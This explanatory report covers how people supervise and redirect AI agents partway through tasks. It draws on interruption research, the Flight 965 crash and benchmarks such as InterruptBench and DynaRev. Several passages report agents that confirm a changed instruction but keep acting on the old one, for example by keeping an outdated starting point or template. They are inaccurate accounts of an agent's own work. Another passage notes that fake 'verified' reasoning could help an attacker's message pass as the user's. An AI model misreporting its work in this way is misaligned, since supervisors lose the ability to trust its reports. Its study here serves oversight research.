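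Ten of the 12 users said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and most found the trace hard to understand. One user missed the end of runs "all the time" despite watching for it. A user without a technical background couldn't judge what the agent was doing and basically trusted it.

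Eleven participants had switched to other work during a wait, and seven had turned to their phones or to social media. They often spent longer on these activities than they intended. Pu and colleagues point out that leaving a running agent differs from the interruptions in most laboratory studies. The agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, so the user has to keep monitoring it while doing something else.

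Some users stayed and planned their next request, but to write it down they had to open another window and lose sight of the run. Pu and colleagues therefore built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one that could read the agent's work but not interfere with it. It pointed out decisions the agent had made without asking and suggested directions to explore. Sixteen people used Sidecar while prototyping a web application and generating a video, and also worked without it.

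Compared with having no help, participants using Sidecar spent less time away from the task and felt more involved in what the agent was doing. Some noticed that their request had left something unspecified, which they would otherwise have discovered in the finished result. They also reported more mental effort, partly from working out how a suggestion related to the agent's current work. A supervisor who feels involved may still not know what the agent has changed, but one who discovers a missing condition during the run can send it while much of the work remains.

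### Which interruptions do little harm

Some interrupted people perform as well as before, or better. Zhou and colleagues cite one experiment in which performance improved after distractions. They also cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2020) in simulated air traffic control, where longer delays impaired people's memory for postponed actions but interruptions did not. Altmann and Trafton mention studies in which interrupted participants finished sooner, perhaps because the interruption made them more alert or because they hurried to make up for it. Hapuarachchi and Edwards describe a 2008 experiment by Gloria Mark and colleagues in which interrupted people kept up by working faster but felt more stress and frustration.

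Part of the difference lies in the interruption itself. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving simple puzzles and found that they took longer to resume a goal when they had set it aside for longer or when the interruption was more complex. Both results fit the memory-for-goals theory, since a long gap gives the old goal time to fade and a demanding task leaves less opportunity to rehearse it. On this evidence, the manager would recover more easily from a colleague's yes-or-no question than from a dispute about an invoice. In research that Cummings reviews, instant messages were also less disruptive when they concerned the current task.

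The timing of an interruption also matters. Cummings describes experiments by Brian Bailey and colleagues that supported interrupting people at a task boundary, after they have finished one step and before they begin the next, when they have fewer half-finished thoughts to lose. Piotr Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) then compared different moments within a task and found that people felt less annoyed and frustrated when interrupted at moments that a model of the task had predicted to be good. Software could therefore hold back messages until a boundary, though Cummings warns that a supervisor might then miss something she needed to know.

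A supervisor may reach a good stopping point in her own work while the agent is in the middle of its task. The manager can finish reading one product page before she answers the phone, which is ideal for remembering her place, but the agent may be only halfway through the list. The more prices it changes during the call, the more she has to relearn. If she can pause it before she picks up, she returns to the catalogue as she left it, as the students did with their tank game, and only has to remember what she intended to do. Otherwise she also has to find out what happened while she was away, perhaps from a display that replays the events she missed.

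## How a change based on outdated beliefs goes wrong

A supervisor who comes back from an interruption writes her new instruction for the situation she remembers. The agent interprets it using its context, the text that the harness supplies to the model at each step, but the result depends on the current situation. So when an instruction changes, the supervisor's beliefs, the agent's context and the actual situation can all differ.

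Suppose the shop manager believes that a kettle costs £30. If the agent has raised the price to £33 and recorded the change, her figure is stale state, meaning information that used to be true, and reading the trace will correct it. But if the website rejected the new price without an error message, the agent's context contains £33 while customers still see £30. In that case her figure is correct, and reading the trace would mislead her. If a colleague has since cut the price to £25 by hand, she and the agent both have the wrong price, and only the product page shows the right one.

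### An email campaign, minute by minute

Suppose a manager asks her agent to email 600 customers a code for 20 per cent off. The agent sends the emails in batches of 50 and finishes a batch every four minutes. At minute 8 she checks the log, sees that 100 emails have gone out, and turns to other work. She comes back at minute 28, having learned that her profit margin is thinner than she thought. A minute later she types "make the discount 10 per cent" without checking the log again. She still has the figure of 100 in mind, but the agent has already finished seven batches, or 350 emails. It is working on the eighth and reads her message only after finishing it, when 400 emails have gone out.

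| Minute | Event | Emails sent | Emails the manager thinks have gone | Discount in the agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Manager checks the log | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 28 | Manager returns | 350 | 100 | 20% |
| 29 | Manager sends her message | 350 | 100 | 20% |
| 32 | Agent finishes batch 8 and reads the message | 400 | 100 | 10% |

She expects 500 customers to get the new offer, but at most 200 will, because the agent sent 300 emails between her last look and the moment it read her message. It sent 250 of them before she returned, and she could have seen this in the log. It sent the other 50 after she returned. To foresee those, she needed to know that batch 8 was under way and that the agent would finish it before reading her message. In Endsley's terms, missing the 250 was a failure of perception, and missing the 50 was a failure of projection.

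She could not have recalled the emails already sent, but knowing how many had gone out might have changed her decision. If one customer in six has the better offer, she can honour it and save money on everyone else. If two in three have it, she may prefer to leave the discount unchanged rather than explain to the remaining 200 why other people are paying less.

### The errors that follow

Her message can go wrong in at least five ways:

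- She changes a step that is already finished. She means her instruction to cover everyone from batch 3 onwards, but batches 3 to 7 have gone. The agent can't carry out that part of her wish, and since she never mentioned those batches, it has no reason to tell her.
- She misses an action under way. Batch 8 goes out with an offer she has already decided against. Stopping the agent abruptly at minute 30 might leave half the batch sent, and she would then have to find out which half, so the moment at which an agent takes in a message matters too.
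- She breaks a dependent step. Every email contains the same code. If the agent lowers the code's value at the checkout, 400 customers will find that their 20 per cent has become 10. If it changes only the wording of the emails, the last 200 customers will read "10 per cent" and get 20. She needs a second code, but she isn't thinking about the checkout.
- She leaves old effects uncorrected. Even if the agent handles the last four batches perfectly, 400 people hold an offer that she no longer wants to make, and nobody has decided whether to honour it.
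- She assumes that the agent has adopted the change. It replies that the discount is now 10 per cent, but the remaining batches use a template file that it saved at the start, which still offers 20. Agents do sometimes fail to carry a new instruction through, as tests of the agents themselves show.

A progress bar reading "350 of 600" would guard against the error about finished batches, but it would not show that the emails share a code or that the agent has an old template. To catch those problems, the manager needs to know how the steps depend on one another and to open one of the emails the agent sends after it replies.

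### Right command, wrong mode

Even a well-informed supervisor can go wrong if she misjudges how the agent will treat her message. Many machines have modes, which are settings that change what a command does. Mode confusion occurs when an operator gives a command that suits a mode the system is not in, such as typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on.

Pilots of highly automated aircraft can lose track of the mode they are flying in. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), Colombia's official account of an air crash, cites Nadine Sarter and David Woods's *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* (1995) for this finding. It also cites Earl Wiener, who often heard pilots ask "What's it doing now?" about their flight computers, even when they had plenty of experience with them.

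An agent can have modes as well. Suppose the shop manager's agent began by drafting emails for her approval and now, with her permission, sends them directly. She forgets this and types "try something cheekier for the next fifty", expecting to review the drafts, but the agent sends all fifty to customers before she sees them. A cockpit displays the current mode somewhere, whereas the only record of the agent's mode may be a sentence she typed forty minutes ago that has scrolled off her screen.

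### The crash of American Airlines Flight 965

The accident that Aeronautica Civil investigated began with a late change of plan. On the evening of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami was descending towards Cali nearly two hours behind schedule. Its flight management system, a computer that can steer the aircraft along a set route, was programmed for an approach to runway 01, where the airline's flights almost always landed. The captain had flown to Cali 13 times, but the first officer had never flown there.

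The aircraft was heading for Tulua, a radio beacon north of the airport where the approach from that side began. Then the following happened:

1. At 21:35 the controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report passing Tulua. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered it. The computer removed every waypoint between the aircraft and Cali from the display, including Tulua.
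2. At 21:36 the controller offered runway 19, which the crew could approach straight ahead. The pilots settled the matter in four seconds. "We'll have to scramble to get down," the first officer said. They now had to find and read a different chart, reprogram the computer, check the entries and descend faster.
3. At about 21:37 one of the pilots told the computer to fly directly to Rozo, a beacon near the runway. The chart labelled Rozo "R". But the computer stored it under its full name, and typing R produced a list of 12 other beacons with the nearest at the top. That was Romeo, in Bogotá, about 130 miles from Cali. The pilot selected it, and the aircraft turned left towards the mountains, still descending.
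4. At 21:38 the first officer asked where they were and then where they were headed. "I don't know," the captain replied. He kept searching the computer for Tulua, which was by now behind them. The display did not show beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them.
5. The crew turned right, back towards the runway. They had flown east for about a minute, so a mountain now lay in between.
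6. At 21:41:15 the ground warning sounded. The first officer applied full power and raised the nose, but neither pilot retracted the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that they had extended to descend faster. The cockpit recording ends 13 seconds later.

The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

The three-way mismatch is clear in step 3, when the pilots believed they were going to Rozo, the computer's route led to Romeo, and the actual terrain to the east was high. The computer was working properly and had an accurate position for every beacon on the route. The pilots could have discovered their mistake by looking at the map. When investigators typed R into a Boeing simulator, a dashed white line pointed off the map to the east-northeast before they confirmed the change. The airline also required pilots to verify the coordinates and get each other's approval before changing course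 through the computer. Aeronautica Civil found that this crew had done neither, mainly because they had put themselves under time pressure.

The crew's attempt to recover resembles the manager's fourth error, leaving old effects uncorrected. They reversed the instruction by turning back towards the runway, but the aircraft was by then a few miles further east and thousands of feet lower, so a turn that would have been harmless from the original course was fatal.

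The speedbrake error comes closest to mode confusion, although speedbrakes are a setting of the wings rather than a mode of the computer. The first officer's commands were right for a steep climb with the speedbrakes stowed, but they were still extended. An initial study found that if the pilots had retracted them one second after starting the climb, the aircraft could have been 150 feet above the point where it hit the mountain and might well have cleared the trees on the ridge.

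### Why nobody went back to the original plan

The pilots had several chances to give up on runway 19, but Aeronautica Civil found no evidence that either reconsidered it. Its report offers two explanations. They may not have thought about how long the preparations would take, and people are generally reluctant to reverse a decision. The report quotes Christopher Wickens on operators who look for information that confirms their first idea and avoid tests that could refute it.

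Fatigue can also make people slower to adjust to a change. Hinss and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants sorted cards by a hidden rule that kept changing. Those who had first done tiring mental work took longer to adapt to each new rule. In some of the other experiments they review, people switched tasks more easily when they had a cue or time to prepare. Investigators found no sign that either pilot of Flight 965 was impaired, but a supervisor who changes an agent's goal at the end of a long day may go on judging its work by the old goal.

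Training did not help the crew either. Three years earlier, a Thai Airways aircraft had hit a mountain near Kathmandu while its pilots were trying to work out their position from the flight computer. American had used that accident in a course that more than 95 per cent of its pilots attended, probably including these two. Aeronautica Civil concluded that warning crews about relying too heavily on automation is not enough, and that pilots who have lost situation awareness can't be expected to notice that they have lost it. If that is true of trained pilots, telling supervisors to "stay aware" of what their agents are doing probably won't help much.

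### How far the comparison with agents holds

As a side effect, the captain's "direct to Cali" instruction removed the intermediate point that the crew needed to work out where they were. A short instruction to an agent can likewise delete steps that the supervisor was counting on. Boeing had already written software that kept intermediate points on the display, but the airline had not installed it on this aircraft.

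The label "R" meant one beacon on the paper chart and another in the computer, even though the same company supplied the data for both. Similarly, a supervisor who writes "update the customer list" may have a different file in mind from the one the agent finds first.

An acknowledgement can also hide a misunderstanding. The captain read back his clearance as "direct to Cali" but also repeated the request to report Tulua, and the controller answered "affirmative". The two men could therefore agree on the words while understanding the route differently. The controller had no radar and knew only what the crew told him. A supervisor who sees only an agent's messages is in a similar position.

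Flight 965 differs from the agent case in other ways. The flight computer did exactly what the pilot selected, and in later tests it carried out such changes within about two seconds. A language model interprets its instructions, so it might have responded with a question about why a flight to Cali should turn towards Bogotá, or misread the instruction in a way that a flight computer couldn't. The agent in the email example also finished a batch during the three minutes before it read its message, whereas Flight 965 had no such delay. Most importantly, many agents can pause with little disruption while a supervisor checks the situation, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its crew reads a chart.

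The accident is also a single case that investigators had to reconstruct. The aircraft's recorders did not store what the pilots typed, so the report doesn't identify which of them entered the R. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995*, the crew began the right turn 87 seconds after the left one by selecting a heading, which disconnected the programmed route. They had then taken control from the computer, but they were already in the wrong place. The case shows that a hurried revision can lead to disaster through a chain of small errors, but not how often hurried revisions go wrong.

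### When people change a robot's route

Experiments offer a less dramatic view of changing plans. Shaikh and Goodrich (2018), in *When does a human replan?*, considered a robot that crosses a map while enemies move around it. The supervisor chooses a trade-off between aims such as speed and stealth, and the robot plans a path to match. They proposed four occasions for reconsidering the path:

- at regular intervals;
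- when the current path no longer matches the supervisor's intent;
- when a new path goes round the obstacles a different way;
- whenever the supervisor presses a "Pause and Replan" button.

To detect a mismatch, the software treats the supervisor's preferences and the path's scores as two arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are identical. Suppose a supervisor gives stealth a weight of 0.8 and speed 0.2, and the path scores 0.8 and 0.2, a perfect match. An enemy then moves closer and the stealth score drops to 0.2. The similarity becomes

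(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (√0.68 × √0.08) ≈ 0.86,

and if that is below a threshold set in advance, the robot asks whether to switch. The measure has a blind spot, because it compares only proportions. If both scores had halved, to 0.4 and 0.1, the similarity would still be 1, although the path had become worse in both respects.

In a 2019 survey reported in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, Shaikh and Goodrich showed 50 online workers still images of the three kinds of prompt that the robot can start itself: timed, mismatch and detour. Each image showed the robot's position, its current path and a suggested alternative. Participants rated how satisfied they were that the robot had asked at that moment and how likely they were to recommend the new path, on scales from 1 (most favourable) to 5 (least favourable). Timed prompts averaged 2.87 and detour prompts 1.81. The paper gives an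 average of 1.82 for mismatch prompts, but the six ratings it lists average 2.01. Participants still preferred both mismatch and detour prompts to timed ones by a statistically significant margin.

The survey respondents may have been responding to the suggested path more than to the reason for the prompt. One of the three timed images scored about 2 on both questions, about the same as the typical mismatch image. For nearly every image, people who liked being asked also tended to recommend the new path. The survey had only three images of each kind, and no respondent was supervising a moving robot or had looked away from one. It measured which prompts people like on paper, but not what they would know when a prompt arrived.

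The automatic prompts also address cases where the world changes but the user's intent stays the same. The shop manager had the opposite problem. Her intent changed during the email campaign, and no software could have detected that before she typed her message. Only the "Pause and Replan" button covers her case, and the survey did not include it.

### What people know about a plan they didn't make

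A supervisor who wants to revise a plan may not have written it. Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, asked 27 people, mostly graduate students, to plan walking routes for astronauts on the Moon. The best route had the best lighting, which depended on the angle of the sun. In two trials, participants chose every waypoint themselves and the computer scored the route's lighting. In the other two, they chose one intermediate point and the computer found the best-lit route through it.

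| | Participant chose the waypoints | Computer planned the path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost above the optimum, easier problem | 4.88% | 0.24% |
| Cost above the optimum, harder problem | 15.53% | 0.25% |
| Average time per route | 242 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Awareness questions answered correctly, out of 4 | 3.19 | 2.33 |

With the computer's help, participants produced better routes in less time but knew less about them. When they chose the waypoints themselves, 22 of the 27 answered at least three factual questions correctly, compared with 11 when the computer planned the path. Some questions asked about the display, such as the position of the sun. Others asked how a route's cost would change if the sun moved, which is the kind of thing a person needs to know before changing a plan.

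The computer-planned trials always came last, however, because a pilot study had suggested that seeing the computer's solutions first would influence how people planned on their own. Boredom may have lowered the later scores, or practice may have raised them and hidden part of the loss. Each condition also tested people's knowledge with only four questions.

Marquez and Cummings review three earlier studies of people replanning, two about aircraft and one about routes past threats and targets. In the first, by Layton and colleagues, pilots had to change a flight path when conditions changed. They relied too much on the computer's proposals and accepted poor routes, perhaps because they explored fewer alternatives once they had seen an answer. Chen and Pritchett gave pilots an emergency that required a new path quickly. Pilots did best when they adopted a plan the computer had loaded in advance,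 though not significantly better than with charts alone, and worst with a planning aid that offered no ready-made plan.

Johnson and colleagues varied the time available from 20 to 125 seconds. Full automation helped most when people had less than 30 seconds, and the advantage shrank as they got more time. At around one minute, people did worse with more automated help. So a supervisor in a hurry may do well to let an agent propose how to revise its own work, if the proposal is sound, but with a little more time she may do better to examine the alternatives herself.

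In all these experiments, people planned or replanned routes, and the experimenters judged the routes. Marquez and Cummings also asked people what they knew about the routes, but before any astronaut was walking them. None of the experiments tested what a supervisor knows when she redirects a system partway through a task.

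## How well agents adopt instructions that change partway through

A supervisor who knows exactly what her agent has done can still get the wrong result if the agent mishandles her new instruction. Even a small correction asks a lot of it. *IHBench* (2026), a test of voice agents, gives the example of a caller making an insurance claim who cuts in with "Actually, it was my work address, not home." Suppose the agent has already put the home address on the claim form and booked an assessor to visit it. It now has to do five things:

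1. Notice that the caller is correcting something, and not merely agreeing or asking a question.
2. Find everything it has based on the home address, including the form, the visit and the choice of an assessor who covers that area.
3. Repair what it has already done, by correcting the form and cancelling the visit.
4. Plan the rest of the claim around the work address, picking up at the right step instead of starting again.
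5. Tell the caller what it has changed and what it could not undo.

### A message 60 per cent of the way through

InterruptBench, which Zou and colleagues published in April 2026, tests how agents handle such messages on the web. It uses 165 tasks on working copies of five websites: a forum, a code-sharing site, an online shop, a shop's management system and a map. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, split each original request into an opening request with a missing, wrong or unnecessary detail and a later message that corrected it. Zou and colleagues checked the results by hand.

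In each trial, the experimenters first let the agent finish the opening request and counted its actions. They then replayed those actions up to a set point, by default 60 per cent of the total, and inserted the message. The agent continued from there, and software compared the outcome with the original, complete request.

Zou and colleagues report the share of tasks that an agent completes within k actions of the message:

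SR(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ I[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent needed after the message to succeed at task i. The function I equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If an agent succeeds at three of four tasks, after 3, 8 and 15 actions, then SR(5) is 25 per cent, SR(10) is 50 per cent and SR(30) is 75 per cent.

The table shows final success rates, calculated from the paper's counts. The first figure in each cell is for agents that never received the message, and the second is for agents that did.

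| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Even the best model failed nearly half the tasks after receiving everything it needed. When an agent succeeded, it usually did so quickly. After an addition to its instructions, Opus completed about 50 per cent of tasks within ten actions and only 55 per cent within thirty.

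Retractions made the least difference, because an agent that follows an unnecessary condition may still reach the right answer. Revisions made the most difference, because an agent that keeps working from a mistaken request almost never reaches the right answer.

### When a message turns success into failure

Without the message, the agents completed only 14 to 22 of the 165 tasks, depending on the model. Under addition, the message turned 1 to 5 of these successes into failures, which is a substantial share for some models. Mistral failed 5 of its 14, DeepSeek 5 of its 19, and Opus 1 of its 22.

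The agents had more successes to lose with retractions. Mistral lost 10 of 21 and Opus lost 6 of 50. (The captions in the paper's appendix swap the labels for gains and losses, but only the reading given here fits the graphs.) Some of the losses may be due to chance, since a model can get a different result when it repeats a task. Still, there seems to be a real risk that a new message will make a weaker agent fail a task it was on course to complete.

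### What the comparison leaves out

The gap between the two figures in each cell mostly measures how much the information in the message helped. For the first figure, the agent worked from an incomplete or mistaken request, and the software graded it on a request it had never seen.

The tests with several messages have the same problem. Opus completed 5 per cent of tasks with no message, 21 per cent with one, 36 per cent with two and 42 per cent with three. But each message supplied another piece of the request, so the rise does not show that interrupting an agent helps it.

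A fairer comparison would give the agent the complete request at the start, but Zou and colleagues report no such run in the paper or its appendices. Without one, we can't tell how many of Opus's failures happened because the information came late and how many happened because the task was too hard for it anyway.

Zou and colleagues varied when the message arrived. Opus completed 47 per cent of tasks when it came 20 per cent of the way through, and 57 per cent when it came 80 per cent of the way through. They conclude that large models handle late messages well, while smaller ones struggle to correct the work they have done by then.

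The evidence for the smaller models is doubtful, however. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical scores on every website at three of the four positions, and so do Qwen and Mistral at the last position, probably because of copying errors. Sonnet's scores look sound, and they fell only from 47 to 42 per cent between the earliest and latest positions.

### The new starting point and the old route

One of InterruptBench's map tasks shows how an agent can accept a message without acting on it. The user asks whether it takes longer to walk or drive to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and by how much. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum elsewhere in the city.

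In the failed run, the agent notes the message but leaves downtown in the "From" box, so it reports the difference between the times the website calculated for the old starting point. In the successful run, the agent replaces the starting point and has the website recalculate both routes before reporting the difference.

The failed agent noticed the message but did not find and repair what depended on the old starting point. The web page still reflected the old instruction even though the new one was in the agent's context. Zou and colleagues found that even capable agents often keep acting on outdated assumptions in this way.

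An agent's acknowledgement doesn't prove that it adopted the new instruction. It could reply "Understood, starting from Randyland" whether or not it had changed the starting point, and its answer, a number of minutes, doesn't show which starting point it used. The supervisor has to look at the "From" box, or ask the agent to report the route it used and check that against the page.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

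Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer or act, so a new instruction may arrive in the middle of one. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues studied this case in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026, first version released October 2025). Their main tests used three fairly small models whose reasoning they could read and edit: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2.

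The experimenters recorded each model's full reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, cut it off between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue. The message was an instruction to stop and answer, an instruction to hurry, or a correction to the problem. Each kind of message led to a different type of failure.

Models that were told to stop often kept reasoning inside their answers, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. On harder problems, some answers were up to ten times their normal length. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning appeared as comments in the code. A user who stops a model to get a quick answer may therefore wait much longer than she expects.

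Models sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately when told to hurry. This made little difference on easy problems, but accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent on hard ones. In one example, a lottery player wins a prize by matching at least two of four numbers and the grand prize by matching all four. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won something. GPT-OSS had correctly counted 115 winning draws, only one of which wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. After the message telling it to hurry, it quickly answered 1/105.

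Corrections are the closest match to a mid-task revision, and they reduced performance the most. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when they came late in the reasoning. Wu and colleagues traced about 80 per cent of the errors after early corrections (at the 30 per cent point) to self-doubt, in which the model generates doubts about the correction instead of applying it. In one programming problem, judges scored bands from 0 to y, and a correction then changed the lowest score to 1. A model went back and forth between the two versions, although it had been instructed to expect and incorporate updates.

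The experimenters added a few sentences, written as if the model were thinking them, saying it had verified that the correction came from the user. This eliminated the losses on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced them on the harder mathematics and programming problems. The result suggests that the models had often understood the correction but did not trust it. However, the models had not actually verified anything, so the same wording might also help an attacker's message pass for the user's.

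These models answered questions and had no website or files to correct, so the study covers only part of what an agent must do. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B version (52.8 against 30.7 per cent). Wu and colleagues could not interrupt the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so they switched off GPT-5.4 Mini's own reasoning and had it write out its thoughts in its answer. It showed all three failures, but this setup weakened it considerably.

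### Agents released in 2026

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports how five newer models did on 181 web tasks, in a test designed to fix some of InterruptBench's weaknesses. Some later messages add a requirement, such as "Only consider nonstop flights", and some replace one. Others replace a requirement only under a condition, such as allowing overnight flights if daytime ones cost over $150 more. The agent then has to check the prices to find out which instruction applies.

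The messages arrive when an agent reaches a stage that any successful run must pass through, such as seeing the first list of flights. On average, the stage for the first message came 57 per cent of the way through a run, close to the 60 per cent used in InterruptBench. But for half the tasks, the earliest and latest agents reached that stage at least 36 percentage points apart. A message sent at exactly 60 per cent can therefore arrive while one agent is still searching and another is comparing its final candidates.

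| Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met | Suitable first reaction to a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 68.8% |

These tasks and their grading differ from InterruptBench's, and an agent has to meet an average of seven requirements to succeed. The success rates therefore do not show that agents have got worse since Opus 4.5 completed 55 per cent of InterruptBench's addition tasks. The ranking also calls for some caution, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the highest rate of complete success, helped build the tasks, decided when to send the messages and graded the results.

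The last column shows how often an agent's next few actions suited the new message. A suitable first reaction only weakly predicted the result. When Opus 5.5 reacted suitably, it met 68 per cent of the requirements that the message introduced or changed, compared with 63 per cent when it did not. The gap was largest for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 59 against 47 per cent. In one failed run, an agent correctly worked out that a new condition made a cheaper option eligible, then chose the more expensive one. A supervisor who sees the agent change direction after her message therefore has only modest evidence that it will finish the job as she asked.

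Zhang and colleagues also ran a small version of the comparison missing from InterruptBench. They gave the agents 30 tasks twice, once with every requirement stated at the start and once with some added along the way. Across the five models, adding requirements along the way raised the score in 32 per cent of cases, lowered it in 28 per cent and left it unchanged in 40 per cent. Opus 5.5 did worse when requirements were added this way, and Qwen and GPT did better.

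Late instructions therefore do not always harm an agent's work, at least when they only add to earlier ones, although the agents needed more actions in most cases. The comparison did not cover messages that replace an earlier requirement, which are the most likely to leave outdated assumptions behind. DynaRev grades an agent's answer and the pages it visited, so it cannot show whether an agent would go back and correct eighteen saved prices.

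The experimenters also tested different ways of handling a new message with one model, DeepSeek. It scored 0.647 out of 1 when it carried on with the new message added. When the experimenters replaced the accumulated messages with a single rewritten request and left the browser as it was, the score rose to 0.718 and the model took fewer actions. Resetting the browser lowered the score to 0.586. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews preferred to stop a wayward agent and start again. The lower score after a reset seems to count against that approach, though the reset agent had to redo its work within what was left of a 100-action limit, and a developer can usually allow more.

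### Old requirements that outlive their withdrawal

Changing requirements during a conversation hurts a model's performance more than the conversation's length does. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) showed this with a test called IntentFlux. The test presents the same final task either in one message or through a conversation in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Some of the withdrawn requirements are traps, chosen because obeying them would change the grade.

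Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, fully solved 58 to 64 per cent of 125 tasks when they received the request in one message, but 18 to 26 per cent in the conversations with the most changes. A control experiment kept the number of turns the same but left the request unchanged after the first message. The average score in the control was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message, compared with 0.469 in the matching conversations with changes.

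Deleting an old requirement may not be enough, because the agent may already have drawn conclusions from it. Suppose a user asks an agent for a hotel with a pool, and the agent picks one at the edge of town. If the user then says the pool doesn't matter, the agent may drop that requirement but keep the hotel, overlooking better ones in the centre. In another common failure, models used the new value but put it in the wrong field.

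*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) found revisions much less harmful. GPT 5.5 solved 99 per cent of school mathematics problems stated in one message and 97 per cent after two revisions. On 50 real programming problems, its score rose from 86 to 90 per cent. Switching twice to a related task did more damage, lowering its mathematics score to 87.5 per cent.

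The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results diverge, although IntentFlux's traps are probably part of the reason. Neither study closely resembles an interruption. In the programming tests, for example, each new message arrived only after the agent had submitted its work on the previous one.

Restating the whole request helped in both studies. When Tack and colleagues repeated the full current request at every turn, GPT 5.5's accuracy at writing database queries after two switches rose from 65 to 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when the whole request came in a single message. In IntentFlux, giving one model the correct final request raised its score from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below 0.778. Using software to estimate the current requirements from the conversation gave a score of 0.467.

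This suggests that a supervisor should send the complete current request, not just the correction. But the experimenters knew the correct request in advance, while a supervisor who has lost track of the task has to reconstruct the request first.

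## How a new instruction should reach a running agent

Even a complete and accurate request can reach an agent too late, or in the middle of an action. The manager of the email campaign sent her message at minute 29, but her agent didn't read it until minute 32, after finishing a batch. How long a message waits, and what the agent does in the meantime, depends on the harness.

Most agents work in turns. A turn starts when the supervisor sends a request and ends when the agent hands control back to her, and it can include hundreds of tool calls. During a turn, she can queue a change for the next turn or send a steering message, which the agent reads while it keeps working. The agent usually reads it at a safe point, a moment between actions when a new instruction won't leave one half done. She can also pause the agent to discuss the change, or give a hard stop, which ends its current work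 at once.

| Method | Action under way | Later actions | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue for the next turn | Finishes | Follow the old instruction until the turn ends | Keep working towards the old goal |
| Steering message | Finishes | Follow the new instruction | Keep the old goal unless the message reaches them too |
| Pause and discuss | Finishes | Wait for a decision | Wait only if the pause covers them |
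| Hard stop | Breaks off | Wait until she restarts the agent | Stop only if the command covers them |

Sub-agents are agents that the main agent launches to do part of its job. None of the four methods undoes what has already been done. By minute 29, at least 350 customers have the old offer, whichever method the manager chooses.

### What the keys do in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents offer several of these methods, but the names and keys differ. In Claude Code, pressing Enter while the agent works "queues" a message, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Interactive mode*. This is closer to steering, because if the agent is running tool calls, the model receives the message as soon as they finish, within the same turn. Commands wait until the turn ends, as do any messages the model hasn't read by then. Unread messages appear in grey, and the supervisor can take them back by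 pressing the Up key.

A long tool call can delay a message, so Claude Code also lets her press Ctrl+Enter to send it without waiting. If the agent is running a shell command or a sub-agent that can move to the background, that work continues there while the model reads her message. For example, if the email agent sends each batch by running a script, pressing Ctrl+Enter at minute 29 could put "10 per cent" in front of the model immediately while the script kept sending emails that offer 20 per cent. If the agent is only writing a response, or running something that cannot move to the background, Ctrl+Enter interrupts the turn. In earlier versions it interrupted the turn in both cases, so a long-time user may expect it to stop work that it now leaves running, which is a form of mode confusion.

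In Claude Code, pressing Esc interrupts the agent's turn. If the supervisor has already queued a message, Claude Code then sends it right away, and the agent starts work again. This suits a supervisor who wants to redirect the agent at once, but one who wants to stop and look around first has to take the queued message back before pressing Esc.

Codex separates queueing from steering more clearly. The Tab key queues text for the next turn, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. Enter puts a new instruction into the running turn, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI TUI Shortcuts and Slash Commands*, a reference on a personal blog. After an interruption, Codex puts unread steering messages and queued drafts back into the input box, according to Cunningham (2026) in *tui*, a note on a change to the program's code. The supervisor can then reread them before she sends anything, whereas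 Claude Code would already have sent them.

Steering may also take effect later than a supervisor expects. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user on OpenAI's forum reported that the Codex app applied a steering message only after the current turn finished. The agent may have been reasoning and writing without calling any tools, and so never reached a safe point.

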